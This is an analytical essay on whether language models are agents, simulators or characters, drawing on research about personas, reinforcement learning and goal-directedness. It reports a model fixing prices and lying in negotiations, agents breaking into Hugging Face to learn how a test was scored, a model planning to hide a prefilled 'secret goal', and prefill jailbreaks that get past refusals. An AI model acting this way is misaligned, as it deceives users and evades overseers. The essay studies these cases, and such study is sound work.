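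Andreas illustrates the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, contradictions included. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. About 31% of the articles the network generated fitted the first type of author, 33% fitted the second, and 36% fitted only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he started the network in the average state for the first type, 89% of its output fitted that type.

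Andreas concludes that the network as a whole isn't an agent, because it has no consistent view from one article to the next, although a researcher can make it act like one of the authors. Real text gives similar results. He describes a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. Setting that unit high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

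Scott Alexander's *Janus' simulators* (2023) describes the pseudonymous writer Janus's idea that language models are simulators, which take on whatever character suits the text so far. In this view, a model can write the words of someone with a goal without having that goal.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* extends this idea from authors to the world. It compares the process that collected the training data to a camera, and treats the model as predicting what the camera will record. A model trained on pictures and sound as well as text predicts what more cameras will record, so the paper counts multimodal models as language models. On this view, adding pictures or sound doesn't turn a simulator into an agent.

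These accounts depend on how the model was trained. Andreas argues that a language model has no single outlook, because its training text expresses many. *Conditioning Predictive Models* assumes that the model always makes the best prediction it can, and never makes a worse one to make later text easier to predict. Pre-training does little to encourage this trade-off, because the model's predictions don't affect the text it sees next.

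Rewards make both conditions less likely to hold, because they favour the same kind of answer in every conversation and depend on how the whole answer turns out. Suppose Andreas had trained his network further, with a reward of 1 for each article that fitted the first type of author and a penalty weight of 0.25 for moving away from the original network. By Korbak, Perez and Buckley's formula, the share of such articles would rise from 31% to 96% in the best possible result. We could describe the resulting network as an agent with the first type of author's beliefs or as a simulator that nearly always picks that type of author, and we couldn't tell from its articles which description was right.

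*Conditioning Predictive Models* calls the second description the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and describes it as plausible but uncertain. The paper also explains how it could be false. To predict people who plan, a model needs some machinery for planning. Rewards for helpfulness might at first make it predict a helpful person. But the model no longer has to predict everything about that person, so training could remove whatever else it used for the prediction and leave a model that uses the planning machinery directly to choose outputs that earn rewards.

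A penalty for moving away from the base model makes this less likely. Developers of reasoning models often use a weak penalty or none, so the hypothesis is less certain for those models than for the chatbots of 2023.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply the simulator idea to finished chatbots. They work at Anthropic and take many of their examples from its Claude models. They argue that pre-training teaches a network to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone who talks to Claude is mainly talking to the Assistant.

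The account explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages a program is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the model didn't become malicious. We would expect this difference if training changes which character the network simulates, because writing bad code on request tells us little about a person's character.

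Marks and colleagues are less sure whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in such a system. By agency they mean roughly what this section calls goal-directed agency, which is having preferences about future states and reasoning about consequences. The network might have no goals of its own and only run the character, like an operating system. Or it might have alien goals and play the Assistant only to achieve them.

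They also describe a possibility between these two. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch characters whenever a user loses interest. The system as a whole would then behave as if it were trying to keep the user there, even though none of the characters would be.

One of their experiments shows that post-training affects more than the Assistant's lines. The researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 got. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply, which it tends to avoid. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it in the user's voice. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the message that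 used different tasks and swapped heads and tails. The base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

A good predictor shouldn't favour either side of a fair coin. If we count only heads and tails, Claude's probabilities would give an average loss of 2.25 nats, compared with 0.69 for the base model. Post-training made the model worse at predicting the coin, in a direction that matched the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues accept that this counts against treating a post-trained model as purely a predictor. But the Assistant's traits may just carry over into everything the network writes, so the result doesn't prove that the network has goals of its own.

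Reinforcement learning can produce agency without any character to imitate. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing a human game. Marks and colleagues think a language model will more easily reuse a character it already has than develop agency without one, but that much more post-training could change this. They suggest this might happen in settings unlike anything in human experience, such as running hundreds of factories directly. If so, a model that learned to run machinery through rewards might not be a simulator in their sense, though a model that describes photographs still could be.

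### Can rewards give a system goals?

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning can give a system goals and so make it an agent in a minimal sense. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of agency. Dretske would count a bird that has learned to eat red pellets as an agent, because learning has connected an internal state that indicates red pellets with pecking at them.

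Butlin thinks this theory is too generous. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas by way of internal states that indicate pandas, but it isn't naturally described as an agent. In his view, it lacks sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. He proposes that a system is an agent if and only if:

1. It produces some outputs selectively in response to inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning.
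2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. It uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it serves to promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

Q-learning, one of Butlin's examples, shows how a system can come to value an action for what it makes possible. The algorithm estimates how much future reward each action leads to, and corrects its estimate after each step by using

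error = R + γ Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the immediate reward, Q(now) is the estimated value of the action just taken, and Q(next) is the estimated value of the best action available afterwards. The number γ makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a program has to pick up a key and then open a door, and only opening the door earns a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let the program correct the whole error each time. Once it has opened the door, it gives that action a value of 1. The next time it picks up the key, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Picking up the key now has a value of 0.9, although it has never earned a reward.

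A model trained only to predict the next token fails Butlin's second condition. In training, its guesses don't affect its later inputs, so it can't learn to write one word for the sake of what comes after. Butlin denies that looking ahead at possible continuations is agency if the model does it only to predict the next word better, so planning a rhyme for that purpose is not a counterexample.

Whether a reasoning model meets the condition depends on what counts as an output. If each token is an output, then each output becomes part of the model's next input. Because the reward depends on the finished answer, training favours early tokens that lead to good later ones, which seems to be what Butlin requires. But if the chain of thought and the answer form a single output, nothing the model does in training affects a later input.

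Butlin's other examples support the stricter reading. He says that systems aren't generally agents if they only learn which of several actions brings the most reward in an environment that never changes. He also says that a translation program isn't an agent just because it compares possible sentences before choosing one, since only the whole sentence is an output. He could say the same about a chain of thought that ends in an answer to a mathematics problem.

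This difficulty largely disappears when developers reward a model for completing tasks outside its own text. A coding system might run a test, read the error message and edit the program. Its actions change what it reads next, and if the reward depends on the finished program, its training is sensitive to instrumental value. The same would be true of a vision-language model trained with rewards to operate web pages from screenshots. On Butlin's account, whether a model takes in text, pictures or sound matters less than whether it was rewarded for the results of a series of actions.

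Butlin thinks that whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. He counts a system with fixed weights as an agent if the right kind of learning explains its outputs, but not if it only learned to copy an agent's behaviour, even perfectly. A small model trained to predict a reasoning model's answers might therefore lack the agency of the model it imitates. Shanahan, who judges the finished model, would presumably disagree.

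Barandiaran and Almendros would object that a model trained with rewards has no goals of its own, because its developers choose the rewards and it does nothing to sustain itself. Butlin explicitly sets aside accounts of agency that focus on biology, including one that Barandiaran helped develop.

A defender of Butlin could reply that a dog didn't choose what it finds rewarding either, because natural selection determined that. But a dog needs to eat to stay alive, while a reasoning model doesn't need arithmetic to survive. Butlin can be right that rewards give a model goals, meaning standards by which its actions succeed or fail, even if Barandiaran and Almendros are right that these goals come from outside. For many safety concerns, it hardly matters where a goal comes from, because a system that pursues a harmful outcome can do the same damage either way.

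### How goal-directed are the models?

A model may do badly at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities. They measured a model's abilities on small tasks, calculated how well a system with those abilities could do on a larger one, and compared this with what the model achieved:

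goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random choices produce towers of 15 cm on average, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75. A model that uses its abilities fully scores 1, even if those abilities are poor.

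The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them any number of times. Each measurement has a typical error of 10%, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging four measurements halves the error, so a model that measures only once is less accurate than it could easily be.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most didn't use their abilities fully, especially when they had to gather information. They often took too few measurements, even though most could estimate a block's height reasonably well when that was their only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

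The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these were hard to test systematically because they often made up the environment's replies. Making up replies is itself a failure of goal-directed agency, since a system can't adjust to the effects of its actions if it invents those effects. The models date from early 2025, so we can infer little about current ones from this result.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model had to move one step at a time through grids with walls, and could see the whole grid as text. It chose good moves less often when grids were larger or had more walls. But its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or mirrored a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that it was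 responding to the route it had to find rather than to a familiar layout.

They then added keys to the grids. In some grids, the model needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, and in others the key had no use.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
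| The same two routes without a key | 75.5% | No key |

The first row is good evidence of goal-directed agency on a small scale, because the model took a detour to get something it needed and then went on to the goal. The second row shows a weakness, because 75% of the model's bad moves in the grids with a key but no door took it towards the key. The last two success rates differ by about four percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

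Arghal and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity. Before the model wrote its reasoning, classifiers could recover a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal. After the reasoning, the activity held less information about the map and more about the next move. The model's moves broadly agreed with the recovered maps. This makes it more plausible that the model was using a representation of the goal, but recovering a map from the network's activity doesn't prove that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

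### Goal, character or habit?

The useless key has several possible explanations. The model may have been pursuing the goal but misjudged whether it needed the key. It may have been writing what a player would do, since keys in games are usually useful. Or rewards in earlier training may have given it a habit of completing anything that looks like a subtask. The program in the Q-learning example could form such a habit, because it would still give the key a value of 0.9 just after someone removed the door.

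Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by changing the value of the outcome. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and researchers then let it eat until it is full. If it keeps pressing as often as before, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers could similarly change the value of an outcome for a model.

| Change | Pursuit of a goal | Imitation of a character | Habit formed by reward |
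|---|---|---|---|
| The usual route is blocked | Finds another route | Finds another if the character would | Tends to repeat the usual steps |
| The outcome loses its value | Stops | Stops if the character would | Tends to continue |
| The prompt describes a different character | Little change if the goal stays the same | Large change | Little change |

The first two explanations overlap. If a character would walk round a wall to reach the exit, a model that imitates the character well also has to find a way round. The system then adjusts its actions to reach an outcome, which is enough for goal-directed agency. A chatbot can therefore have goals on Marks and colleagues' account. At least some of them belong to the character, and the network may or may not have others.

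The same uncertainty applies when models break rules. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked to run a simulated business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

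A model might fix prices because it is pursuing profit, because it is playing a ruthless trader, or because similar tactics earned rewards in training. To test these explanations, researchers could tell the model that profits from price-fixing won't count towards its result. A model pursuing a good result should then stop, whereas one acting from habit might carry on. Without such comparisons, an incident can show that a model is capable of harmful behaviour but not why it behaved that way. A few incidents also can't show whether reasoning models break rules more often than other models.

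For reasoning models in simple settings, the evidence favours a limited form of goal-directed agency. GPT-OSS-20B found routes through unfamiliar grids and fetched keys when it needed them, which is hard to explain as a fixed habit. But the experiment didn't include a matching model trained without reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether rewards produced this ability, and a model trained only on examples might have it too.

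### Does a model treat its actions as its own?

Keshet also requires that an agent attribute its actions to itself. People show this partly in how they talk about themselves, but models often write things about themselves that are plainly false. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

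Marks and colleagues, who collected these examples, attribute them to the many human characters in the training text. Researchers can also change how a model describes itself. Anthropic reports that models such as Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B invented other identities when their internal activity was pushed away from the pattern associated with the Assistant. Some gave themselves new names and professional experience. This fits Alexander's point that a chatbot's self-descriptions are part of the simulation, just as a character's confession in a novel is part of the fiction.

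A model that describes itself falsely could still own its actions, just as a woman who misremembers what she was wearing when she made a promise is still bound by it. Accurate self-descriptions wouldn't establish ownership, because developers can train a model to give them.

A more informative question is whether a model distinguishes its own words from words someone else inserted. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply and let the model continue. Anthropic's researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips" and then planned how to hide this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude this goal.

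People use the same method to get around a model's refusals. If they start its reply to a harmful request with "Sure, I'm happy to help you", the model may comply. In both cases, the model continues from someone else's words as though they were its own, whereas a person who found a stranger's sentence in her diary would probably object to it or at least wonder how it got there.

This is stronger evidence against self-attributed action than a false claim about a blazer is. It happens because the software feeds all earlier tokens back to the network in the same form, whoever wrote them. A model might still notice an inserted sentence, because it would have given some of the tokens a very low probability. Researchers could insert sentences into some replies, leave others alone, and ask the model which ones it had written. If it answered correctly even when the inserted sentences matched its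 usual style, it would have some ability to recognise its own output. That would be modest introspection, but it wouldn't show that the model endorsed what it had written.

In the coin-flip experiment, by contrast, a preference from post-training affected Claude's output even when it was writing as the user. This looks more like a lasting disposition of the network than a trait of the Assistant character. But the output didn't present the preference as Claude's own, so the result supports goal-directed agency more than ownership.

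Consistency is another possible sign of ownership, because people who stand by a claim usually try not to contradict it. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model answered yes in its chain of thought but began its reply with no, then corrected itself and apologised for the confusion. Keshet expects a person with contradictory views on promises to notice the conflict and give up one side, and the model did this within a single reply. The apology is weak evidence of ownership, since apologies are common in the training text. The correction is better evidence, but only of the model's ability to use what it has just written.

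Keshet's own example involved separate conversations, where the evidence is weaker. Arghal and colleagues ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each grid, and its choices varied more from run to run on harder grids. This variation alone doesn't count against ownership, since people also take different routes on different days. Greater consistency wouldn't show ownership either, since reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more alike without giving it any memory of its earlier answers.

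In the coin-flip experiment, the post-trained model showed a preference that its base model lacked. But none of these experiments compares a reasoning model with an ordinary chatbot built from the same base, or a text-only model with one that handles images or speech. Training to reason evidently doesn't prevent the problems, since o3 made up a laptop and Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its own chain of thought. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer of them in models that handle images or sound, even one like Moshi that keeps its own speech separate from the user's.

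Developers can supply some of the missing continuity with software. A coding agent might write "I promised not to change the tests" in a file and read the note at the start of its next session. It could then keep the promise for weeks, which no chatbot without such notes could do. But the agent might follow the note in the same way if someone else had written it. To show that the promise was its own, it would need some way to tell its own notes from other people's, and a reason to treat them differently.
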